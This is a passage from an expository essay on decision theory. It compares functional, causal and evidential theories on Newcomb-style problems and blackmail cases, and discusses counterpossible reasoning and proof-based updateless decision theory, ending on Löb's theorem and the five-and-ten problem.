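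The causalist's dominance argument also no longer works, since two-boxing now pays more only in the row with a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every way of supposing an option has its own version of dominance, so dominance cannot settle which way is right. They compare the causalist to someone who imagines a working calculator showing 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that a causalist who considers taking one box is considering a scenario in which the decision function returns "one box". That answers the objection for today's run, but if the predictor ran the same program yesterday, the causalist still has to say what that run returned.

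The gene is different because it doesn't compute anything that the chooser's procedure computes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000. No arrow runs from the procedure to the lesion, so the probability of cancer is the same under either option and the chooser should smoke. They support the distinction with Yudkowsky's argument that a causal decision theorist would gladly make a binding commitment to one-box before the forecast but would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, so the two problems must differ in some way that matters. Causalists can accept this and still deny that the difference matters once the predictor has made its forecast.

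### An opponent who usually mirrors the chooser

The procedure node also works when two agents match only approximately. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causalist with credence p that the opponent will cooperate expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and so defects whatever p is, even against an exact copy.

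Suppose the opponent does what the chooser does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The opponent's act then depends on the chooser's procedure and on a random variable. Setting the procedure gives

- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the chooser should cooperate. If the opponent mirrors the chooser with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting 3 − 2q, so cooperation is better when q is above 0.75. Newcomb's problem needs much less. With the usual prizes, a forecast that is right just over 50.05% of the time is enough to favour one-boxing.

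### When the copy came first

Choosing policies instead of acts solved some of the problems with predictors, but Soares and Fallenstein use retro-blackmail to show that this is not enough for a causalist who leaves the decision procedure alone. As in counterfactual blackmail, the virus will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but here the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent may still rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but the researcher works out from the original code how the agent will use that opportunity.

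The agent's results, in millions of dollars, depend on what it supposes:

| Supposition | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own policy changes; the forecast stays at "will pay" | −100 | −150 |
| Only the agent's own policy changes; the forecast stays at "will refuse" | 0 | 0 |
| The procedure's output changes, and the forecast with it | −100 | 0 |

The causal agent compares policies within each of the top two rows. Its present policy has no causal influence on the copy that the researcher is studying, so paying is never worse than refusing and may save $50 million. If the agent is sure that the copy will pay, it would spend $49 million to avoid being turned into an agent that refuses. The researcher can foresee that the agent will pay, and so releases the virus. An agent that intervenes on the procedure uses the bottom row and refuses, so the researcher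 leaves it alone.

A causal agent that was already running would not benefit from an earlier opportunity to commit. It would reason that any future blackmailer will study a separate instance started from the original code, which will make its own choice. If that instance commits to refusing, no blackmail will happen, whatever the agent does. If it doesn't, the agent is better off staying free to pay.

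### Six theories on two axes

Choosing policies and supposing outputs are thus independent changes to decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies theories by which of these changes they make. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the decision rule, which is the same as a policy in problems with a single decision.

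The classification has two axes. The first is how a theory supposes an option, which it can do by conditioning on the option or by intervening on it physically or logically. Suppose two computers are about to compile identical source code into agents. A physical intervention changes what the compiled program does on one computer, while a logical intervention changes what the code compiles into wherever it occurs. The second axis is whether the theory updates on the observation and evaluates the act, or is updateless and evaluates the rule.

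| Theory | Method | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on act and observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Condition on rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervene physically on act, condition on observation | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | Intervene physically on rule | One box | One box | Defect |
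| Updating functional | Intervene logically on act, condition on observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Functional | Intervene logically on rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem because it is updateless, and it cooperates with a twin because its interventions are logical. Updateless causal decision theory one-boxes in Newcomb's problem only because the graph has an arrow from the chooser's rule to the forecast, as if the predictor had examined the rule itself. If the predictor ran a separate copy, and the chooser intervenes on her own rule after the copying, the graph has no such arrow. Updateless causal decision theory then takes both boxes, for the same reason it pays in retro-blackmail.

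The classification simplifies functional decision theory slightly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, an agent that has seen x chooses only the procedure's output on x, not its outputs on other inputs. MacDermott and colleagues describe the agent as choosing the whole rule, which gives an output for every input. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer that version, though they say it makes no difference in the cases they discuss. The difference would matter in Dai's problem of the two numbered copies, where evaluating one output at a time can leave both copies with nothing.

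MacDermott and colleagues also ask how anyone could learn the probabilities that each theory needs. For an evidential theory, an experimenter could in principle watch similar agents and record their choices and payoffs. For a causal theory, the experimenter could assign acts to such agents at random, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignments. A theory that changes the output of the decision procedure would need an experiment that sets a function's output everywhere at once, and nobody has described one. They call this the theory's "epistemic problem" and suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

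### Which processes compute the function

All of these calculations took the arrows as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding the arrows from observation and experiment is "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory, and that it may not be possible with graphs of this kind.

Even exact copies of the chooser's algorithm can be hard to recognise. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an opponent might run it in another programming language or in a deliberately obscured form. A detailed model of the world would also be written in terms of molecules, so someone would first have to work out which algorithms those molecules are running. Detecting every copy would still not produce the graph for the opponent who mirrors the chooser 80% of the time, because that opponent's program is not a copy. Other agents may rely on a rough model of the chooser, or run algorithms that correlate with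 hers without referring to it. A complete theory would have to determine how much each agent's behaviour changes when her output does.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) argues that most predictors would not compute the chooser's function. For example, a predictor might look only at nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Functional decision theory would then treat the match between forecast and choice as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, although the theory's appeal came largely from its one-boxing. Abram Demski suggested in reply that defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

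The nationality example, though, divides the theories only if the chooser doesn't know her own nationality, or if the predictor used some other fact about her that she cannot see. If she knows that she is Scottish and the predictor used only her nationality, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes.

MacAskill also expects abrupt changes in the theory's advice. If a series of cases starts with a gene and makes it gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor, at some point a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Defenders reply that any rule for picking the best option switches suddenly when two options change places in the ranking, as cooperation and defection do at 75% in the prisoner's dilemma. That reply works if dependence comes in degrees, so that the expected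 utilities move smoothly towards the crossing point, but if a process either computes the function or doesn't, the expected utilities themselves jump.

His deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours would not. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator returns the negative of each correct answer. If it means "positive", the calculator does the same arithmetic as ours in a different notation. The calculator is physically the same in both cases. Whether the predictor ran the chooser's algorithm would likewise depend on how someone interpreted its symbols, so the theory would recommend one box under one interpretation and two under another.

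One answer is that the decision problem connects the symbols to results, so the reading doesn't have to be arbitrary. If the chooser's program prints "one box" and the predictor's copy prints the same thing in French, we can interpret each printout by whether it leads the predictor to fill the box. This resolves the worry about notation, but it does less for MacAskill's further worry that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy matched the chooser's procedure under a strange mapping, then supposing that the procedure had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out. He thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which physical systems can suffer, but that only gives us a reason to look for an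 account.

### The bomb and other disputed verdicts

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of functional decision theory, argues that one-boxing must be right if we assume that the agent's choice and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. Critics can accept that the agent and the predictor compute the same function and still deny that the agent should evaluate an option by supposing that the predictor's run, which is already over, had a different output. Their strongest cases are those where the agent can see the result of that run.

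In MacAskill's Bomb, the chooser must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the chooser and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right box. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted the chooser would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. The chooser is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

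Functional decision theory recommends the left box. If the procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, the box would be empty and the chooser would save $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. Functional decision theory violates this principle because it recommends the left box even to someone who knows that taking it means burning to death.

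Demski answers that we should judge a policy by its expected utility under the credences that define the problem, before the chooser sees the bomb. Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing V dollars. Taking the left box costs V divided by a trillion trillion on average, while taking the right box costs about $100, so the left box is the better policy unless V is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares a chooser who faces the bomb to a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost. As with counterfactual mugging, this argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that a chooser should stop averaging over cases already ruled out.

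The verdict also depends on what the predictor showed the simulated chooser. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies that the predictor forecast what the chooser would do on seeing the bomb. If the simulated chooser saw an empty left box instead, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left holds a bomb, so functional decision theory gives the same answer as MacAskill.

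Schwarz presents a milder case in which someone can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts very reliably who will pay, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. However, the theory does not always recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, refusing is the better policy only if he mistakenly approaches fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse.

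In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he values even a miserable existence very highly. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the procedure returned "no children", he would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have children. A causalist in his position has none and lives a better life. A commenter objected that the father must have reasoned in the same way about the grandfather, and so on without end, and that the story is inconsistent if each man's decision perfectly matches his father's. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect matches in mind, and that he could see no statistical sense in which functional decision theorists do better.

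Defenders could answer by counting the possible sons who never exist because their fathers followed a different theory. Schwarz does not think such comparisons identify the right theory. He would ask which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the chooser came to face them, and he expects causal decision theory to win that test. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare how agents fare overall in "fair" problems, where the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it decides. MacAskill objects that they never define this class precisely. Each side assumes much of what its test is supposed to establish, because the tests differ on whether a theory gets credit for the situations its followers avoid.

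Both critics propose other ways to get the benefits. Schwarz would change what agents care about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A clone who cares equally about both sentences counts a total of two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so silence is never worse for her. MacAskill would keep causal decision theory but apply it to characters as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even though a cooperative character is the right one to have. Neither proposal fully handles copied code. Caring about others gives no reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem, where only the chooser's own money is at stake, and a character acquired after the copying has no causal influence on the copy.

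Schwarz also objects to how the theory is described. Its defenders often write as if they were calculating what would happen if the chooser performed an act. But in blackmail cases they give refusal a high score because the blackmailer would probably stay away, leaving the victim with nobody to refuse. Schwarz says they are instead supposing that the procedure returns "refuse" on a certain input. Treating policies as the options removes part of the difficulty, since a victim can have a policy of refusing without ever receiving a demand. However, the "if" in P(π □→ o) still has to introduce a claim about what a function returns, and for a deterministic program all but one of these claims are mathematically false.

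## Supposing that a fixed program returns something else

What a given program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact. Suppose that d, the chooser's program in Newcomb's problem, returns "two boxes" on the input describing the boxes. Asking what would have happened if d had returned "one box" then supposes something impossible. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Functional decision theory relies on counterpossibles, and Kocurek writes that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves regard the lack of a full account of them as the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

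Some counterpossibles seem to make good sense. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It seems right that if P = NP were true, the encryption that protects the internet would fail, and this would still seem right if someone proved the hypothesis false. But in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so logic alone gives no reason to prefer this counterfactual to the claim that encryption would be unaffected.

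### What the standard semantics implies

If A is impossible, there are no nearest possible worlds where A is true. Lewis's condition for A □→ B, that B is true at all of them, then holds trivially, so every counterpossible is true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, illustrates how odd this is with the claims that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different, and that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. These claims seem incompatible, but the standard account makes both true because whales could not have been fish.

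In Newcomb's problem, the chooser has not yet worked out what d returns and has credence 0.5 in each answer. "If d returned 'one box', the opaque box would be full" is true when d returns "one box" and the box is full, which has credence 0.495. It is also vacuously true when d returns "two boxes", which has credence 0.5, so its probability is 0.995. "If d returned 'one box', the opaque box would be empty" has probability 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505. The two probabilities add up to 1.5, as they did for the material conditional.

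The problem gets worse if the chooser works out what d returns, because the formula then gives the higher expected utility to whichever option d does not return. Someone certain that d returns "two boxes" has to assign probability 1 to every outcome under the supposition that it returns "one box". The expected utility of one-boxing is then the sum of the four payoffs in the table, 0 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,001,000 = $2,002,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. Someone certain that d returns "one box" gets the same $2,002,000 for two-boxing, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing.

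Some philosophers still defend the standard account and appeal to how people use counterpossibles in conversation to explain why some of them seem false. Even if these philosophers are right about English, decision theory would need a different conditional.

### Worlds where mathematics is different

Daniel Nolan, and later Francesco Berto and co-authors, keep the idea of nearness but add impossible worlds. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, by Kocurek and Jerzak, sets out a version in which an impossible world is the set of sentences true at it. The set need not contain everything that follows from its members, so a world can include "d returns 'one box'" and the axioms of arithmetic without including 0 = 1. A □→ B is true if B is true at all the nearest worlds, possible or impossible, where A is true. "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" can then be false,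 because hydrogen peroxide is toxic.

This removes the vacuity, but the chooser still has to decide which impossible worlds are nearest. Suppose that d returns "two boxes", no fault occurred, and the opaque box is empty. In one impossible world, d returns "one box" in both runs and the box is full. In another, today's run returns "one box", yesterday's returned "two boxes", and the box is empty, although both computers ran d correctly. The second world matches the actual past but adds a further contradiction, since d returns two different answers. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is 0.99 if avoiding contradictions matters more for nearness, and 0.5 if matching the past matters more. The account therefore does not settle the question on which functional and causal decision theory disagree.

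Schwarz raises a related problem. Suppose d returns one answer in this problem and another in an unrelated one. If we suppose that d returns a different answer here, does its answer in the unrelated problem stay the same? If that answer can change, the theory may recommend an option here because of the benefits of choosing differently in the unrelated problem.

He also doubts that supposing a mathematical falsehood works in this selective way. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and refute it by accepting that everything that follows from it would be true, including a contradiction. If decision makers had to suppose impossibilities in the same way, every outcome would again follow from every rejected option. Believers in impossible worlds can answer that people use different standards for different purposes. Someone trying to refute a supposition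 counts everything derivable from it, while someone who asks what would happen to encryption if P = NP does not. This answer makes selective supposition legitimate, but it does not specify which consequences a decision maker should count.

### Arrows between mathematical facts

Jonathan Schaffer, Alastair Wilson and others extend causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. The logical nodes of functional decision theory work much the same way. Setting the node for d's output to "one box" causes no explosion, because the calculation uses only the equations in the model and never combines the new output with the code that contradicts it.

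The results then depend on where the arrows go. Suppose that d calculates an expected utility for each option and returns the option with the larger number. If the chooser intervenes on the output, the two numbers stay the same and d returns the option with the smaller one. A predictor that runs d to the end will forecast the new output. But a predictor that stops after calculating the two numbers, and infers the choice from them, will still forecast "two boxes", even if it has been just as accurate in the past. To change that forecast, the chooser would have to intervene on the numbers, and suppose that some arithmetic had come out differently.

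Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail if we suppose that a program returns something it does not return, and how that affects other logical statements. They were unsure whether these questions have meaningful answers. A graph provides answers only for the facts that someone has already put into it.

### Giving the words a different meaning

Kocurek and Jerzak think that some apparently informative counterpossibles involve a change of meaning. Their example is the claim that if intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis would be either true or not true. The standard axioms can neither prove nor refute this hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets, and "either A or not A" is not a general law of intuitionistic logic, so the claim seems false. But we describe imagined situations in our own language. If people had used "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" as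 names for different objects, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus, because both are our names for Venus. Likewise, if "or" and "not" keep their classical meanings, "either the hypothesis is true or it is not" stays true under any supposition. The claim can be false only if the "if" part changes what those words mean.

For counterpossibles in general, the method pairs an interpretation of the words with a possible world. The chooser considers pairs that make the "if" part true and checks whether they also make the "then" part true. Kocurek suggests that this also explains how people could know a counterpossible, since they can work out what would be true if a word had another meaning.

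In Newcomb's problem, we could reinterpret "d" as the name of d*, a program that differs from d only by returning "one box" on this input. Reinterpreting "d" does not change what is in the box, so we also have to choose a world to go with the new meaning. The sentence "d returns 'one box'" is true of the chooser whether both computers run d* or only the chooser's does. The box is full in the first case, unless there was a fault, while in the second its contents stay as they are.

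Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which alternatives are reasonable, and that the problem of counterpossibles in a sense remains. He suggests that artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning to find which orderings or graphs earn the most utility in typical situations. That could produce a useful method, but the training would have to reward some way of dealing with predictors, and causal and functional decision theorists disagree about what counts as success in cases with predictors.

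### Whether the results are still probabilities

Schwarz argues that supposing an impossibility may leave the chooser with no probabilities at all. A chooser who supposes that d returns "one box" presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since they could not evaluate anything without it. But arithmetic, together with the code, entails that d does not return "one box". The axioms of probability require the chooser to be certain of anything their certainties entail, so the chooser would have to be certain both that d returns "one box" and that it does not.

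Kocurek puts the worry in a general form:

1. Suppose a contradiction, "A and not A", and give it probability 1.
2. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so A and "not A" both have probability 1.
3. But the probability of "not A" has to be one minus the probability of A, which is 0.

He replies that the argument confuses two meanings of "not". The theorist who states the axioms uses classical negation, so "not A" is true at a world exactly when A is not true there. The agent may reason with a different negation. At an impossible world, A and the agent's "not A" can both be true, while the theorist's "not A" is false. Steps 1 and 2 use the agent's negation and step 3 uses the theorist's, so the probabilities are consistent. The same distinction applies to entailment. Once impossible worlds are included, the axioms of arithmetic can be true at a world where d returns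 "one box", so the agent can be certain of the axioms without being certain of what d really returns.

This answers the formal objection, but the expected-utility formula also requires outcomes that don't overlap. A chooser who supposes that d returns "one box" might assign probability 0.9 to worlds where the opaque box is only full and 0.1 to worlds where it is both full and empty. "Full" then has probability 1 and "empty" has probability 0.1. The axioms allow this because the two descriptions overlap, but the formula would count the overlapping worlds twice. The theorist needs to either exclude such worlds or treat "both full and empty" as a separate outcome with its own utility. Excluding them seems reasonable in Newcomb's problem, where only the fact about d has to be impossible and the contents of the box can be ordinary.

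Schwarz's objection also applied to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they could adapt James Joyce's representation theorem, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on rational preference. The theorem requires an option to be true when it is supposed, and refusing blackmail fails this condition if the blackmailer stays away under that supposition. Kocurek's distinction between two kinds of "not" does not address this problem, but treating policies as the options does.

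### Supposing a different procedure

The impossibility arises only if the supposition is about d itself. In the earlier lottery example, ticket 17 won. Someone who asks what would have happened if the winning number had been even is supposing that another number won, not that 17 is even. Kocurek suggests reading "my decision procedure" in the same way, as whatever procedure I have. On this reading, my decision procedure could have returned "one box", because I could have had a different procedure. He argues that most people should reason like this anyway, since they do not know exactly which function describes their own decision-making.

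The impossibility returns under an assumption he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let D stand for whatever procedure the chooser has, while d names the one it actually has. Writing P(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the supposition that Y, the assumption is

P(D = d ‖ D returns a) = P(D = d ‖ d returns a) = 1.

A chooser who satisfies Counterfactual Robustness remains certain of having procedure d even while supposing a different output. Supposing that "my procedure" returns "one box" then amounts to supposing that d returns "one box". The assumption also conflicts with a principle that many believers in impossible worlds accept, that every possible world is nearer than every impossible one. A world where the chooser has a different procedure is possible, but Counterfactual Robustness implies that it is farther away than an impossible world where d returns something other than its actual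 output.

Kocurek thinks the assumption may suit a few people, such as someone who has learned their decision procedure from brain scans, or a theorist sure of following one theory whatever it recommended. It may also suit artificial agents that can read their own source code. But knowing the code doesn't make the assumption true. Someone who knows that 17 won can still suppose that another number did, and a program that has read its own code can suppose that it had other code. Schwarz makes a similar point about functional decision theory, whose agents are certain that they follow the theory and hold this fixed under every supposition. He sees no reason to hold it fixed, and proposes that choosers instead suppose that they are the sort of agent that would pick A when faced with this problem. This supposition is possible because such agents could exist.

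Both proposals lead to one-boxing if the predictor copied the chooser's code. If the chooser had started with a different procedure, the predictor would have copied that one. But suppose that the chooser's builders took d from a textbook, and that the predictor ran the textbook program without examining the chooser. If the builders had given the chooser a different procedure, the textbook would still contain d. The forecast would have been the same, so two-boxing is better, even though the predictor runs the same program as in the first case.

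*Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes a passage that explains why functional decision theorists want more than this. When an agent that actually uses d imagines using another function, it must also imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like that function. This again requires an account of what would happen if d returned something else.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes that, to suppose that d returns "one box", the chooser should find a similar function that does return it and substitute that function into every process linked to the choice, including the textbook predictor's run. The resulting world is consistent because each computer correctly runs the program it contains. The post does not specify how similar the new function must be, and the chooser still has to know which processes are linked.

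The table shows the probability of a full box if the chooser starts with credence 0.5 that d returns each answer and then supposes one-boxing. The row for d's own output assumes that both runs depend on a single node.

| Supposition | Predictor copied the chooser's code | Predictor used the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| d returns "one box" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The chooser had a different procedure from the start | 0.99 | 0.5 |
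| The chooser's procedure changes after the forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A similar function replaces d in every linked process | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Chris_Leong also considers choosers whose knowledge leaves them only one consistent option. If a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box only for one-boxers, someone who sees the money can infer that they will one-box. To make the choice meaningful, the chooser erases both the decision and the sight of the money, then compares one-boxing with a full box, worth $1,000,000, and two-boxing with an empty one, worth $1,000.

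Erasing too much also causes problems. Suppose that one-boxers will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. If the chooser also forgets that it will try to get the most money, neither option has a definite value. The post solves this by comparing whole policies. One-boxing and then taking $2,000 yields $1,002,000, while two-boxing and then taking $10 million yields $10,001,000.

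### Supposing different source code

Agents that have read their own code can combine this idea with policy selection. Suppose that a robot reads its code, finds that it is d, and takes two boxes. Later it asks what would have happened if it had taken one box after reading d. On the view known as policy-dependent source code, this question contains a mistake, because a robot with that policy would have had different code and so would not have read d. This avoids supposing that d itself returns something else.

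If a fixed program had returned something else, its programmers would have had to write something else, for some earlier reason. If the predictor copied the robot's code, its copy would have been different too. If the predictor used a textbook instead, whether its copy would have been different depends on how far back the differences go. The textbook might have contained another program, or the programmers might have departed from the textbook.

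Many programs would produce any given policy, so the robot has to decide which one it would have had. Choosing the most probable one can lead to bad decisions. For example, a robot may have learned over many rounds that going left earns $10 and going right earns $5. To evaluate going right, it considers what sort of robot would go right after that experience. Perhaps such robots are mostly found in unusual worlds, and going right earns $100 in 10% of those worlds and $5 in the rest. The robot then values going right at 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = $14.50, which is more than $10, so it goes right and gets $5. Someone who refuses to smoke because smokers tend to have a bad gene makes the same mistake.

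The obvious remedy is to change d's code as little as possible, so that only its output in this one situation differs. The rest of the world then stays the same, and going right is worth $5 again. But the edited program is an optimiser with a single exception written into it, and an environment could detect and penalise such exceptions. The robot would then reject an option because of the edit it used to suppose taking it.

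### Betting on what arithmetic entails about you

*Decision-making under determinism*, a post on Schwarz's website, traces the causalist's trouble with determinism to the fact that something can follow from facts outside a person's control and still be within it. Arithmetic raises the same difficulty for functional decision theory. Let Q be the proposition that the axioms of arithmetic entail that your program returns "bet 2", and suppose you can choose between these bets:

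| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than bet 2 in each column. But if your program returns "bet 1", Q is false and you lose $1. If it returns "bet 2", Q is true and you win $1, so you should clearly take bet 2.

The objection is that functional decision theory seems to recommend bet 1. Like causal decision theory, it holds fixed whatever is not downstream of the choice, and the axioms of arithmetic do not seem to depend on any choice. Defenders can answer that the axioms stay fixed but what they entail about your program depends on its output. With an arrow from the output to Q, bet 2 wins $1 and bet 1 loses $1. This is the right answer, although it requires supposing that the same axioms and code have a different consequence.

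Supposing that you had a different program gives the right answer without supposing anything impossible, provided that Q is about whatever program you have. If you had a program that returns "bet 1" as a matter of arithmetic, Q would be false. But the method gives the wrong answer if Q is about the program in the textbook, which you know to be the same as yours. If you had a different program, the textbook's program would still return what it actually returns, so Q would keep its truth value and bet 1 would look better by $9. Yet anyone who has the textbook's program and takes bet 1 loses $1. The proposals that avoid impossible suppositions by changing only the chooser's procedure therefore fail here, because they leave Q unchanged, just as they leave the textbook predictor's forecast unchanged.

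*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, another post on Schwarz's website, suggests why causal decision theory might give no advice about Arif Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws. When a bet concerns propositions that settle which act the agent performs, the supposition that the agent performs a given act may be undefined. The same could be true of bets on arithmetic. A theorist could accept this as a limit on counterfactuals, but someone writing a program that may face such a bet still has to give it a way of choosing.

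## Deriving the outcome by proof

A program can also evaluate its options without supposing that arithmetic is different, by looking for theorems about its own output. Let A() be the policy that the chooser's program returns. Let E() be a program that computes the outcome of the whole situation and contains the chooser's program as a part. For each policy π and outcome o, the chooser looks for a proof of

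A() = π → E() = o,

where the plain arrow is the material conditional. If there is a proof, the chooser acts as if P(π □→ o) were 1. This method is proof-based updateless decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev published a precise model of it in 2011, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines one of its weaknesses.

Requiring a proof avoids some of the trouble the material conditional caused earlier. If the program returns "two boxes", every material conditional that starts with "if it returns 'one box'" is true. But the program can prove all of them only if it can prove that it will not return "one box". The method therefore works only if the program cannot prove too much about its own choice.

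### The algorithm

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be coded as numbers, so PA can also prove facts about what programs return. Soares and Fallenstein give the algorithm in this form:

1. List the outcomes from best to worst.
2. Start with the best outcome o. Go through the policies in order, and return the first π for which PA proves "A() = π → E() = o".
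3. If there is no such policy, move to the next outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If the list of outcomes runs out, return the policy that comes first alphabetically.

A() can be this very algorithm applied to its own code, because a program can contain a complete description of itself.

Suppose two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, which for each player are 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. The algorithm first looks for a proof that cooperating leads to 3. There is none, because if A() cooperates, so does the copy, and the result is 2. There is also no proof that defecting leads to 3, because the copy would defect too and the result would be 1. The algorithm then looks for a proof that an action leads to 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

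With the same search, the program refuses retro-blackmail. The best outcome is losing nothing, and PA proves that refusing leads to it, because the instance the researcher studies runs the same code and would also refuse. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, neither option provably leads to $1,001,000, but one-boxing provably leads to $1,000,000, so the program takes one box.

The program only has to search for proofs about the outcome. Any such proof has to take account of the program's copies, however their code is written, so nobody has to specify where the copies are or draw the graph that functional decision theory needed.

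No real computer can carry out this search. To move from one outcome to the next, the program must determine that no proof of any length exists, and no ordinary program can do this for every statement. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions correctly. They accept this because they want to define the best option, not to offer a practical algorithm.

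The method also does not assign probabilities. If the forecast has a 1% chance of a fault, PA cannot prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The programmer could make E() return the average payoff, and the search would then find $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. But this works only because the probability of a fault is given in the problem. The search cannot help an agent who has to estimate that probability, or who faces other agents whose behaviour PA is too weak to derive.

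An agent that chooses by proof can do badly even when every proof is available to it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Slepnev, in which a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't know the details of how the program works but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9. The program proves that the human writes 9, finds that its best provable outcome is $1, and writes 1. The program would have done better if the human had thought it was a worse predictor.

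### A program that always returns Low

Soares and Fallenstein also use the algorithm to identify the best option for another program. Suppose an environment's outcome is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the program A() consists of the single instruction "return Low". PA proves that A() does not return Med. It then proves, by the principle of explosion, that if A() returns Med, the outcome is 3. It proves the same about High. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

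The recommendation depends entirely on the order of the list. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program has options at all, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent. Restricting the method to choosers would not solve the problem, because the same thing happens to any program, however sophisticated, if PA can prove that it will not take some act, and a definition of the best option should still work when the agent is predictable.

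### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

The trouble is worse when a program evaluates its own options. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. It can read its own code and the environment's. It should take the $10, but programs using some versions of the method take the $5 because they prove that taking the $10 would give a payoff of $0.

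The proof relies on Löb's theorem. Write □P for "PA proves P". The theorem states that

if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P,

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, if PA proves that a proof of P would guarantee that P is true, then PA already proves P. This is surprising, because anyone who trusts PA believes that □P → P holds for every P. PA itself can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

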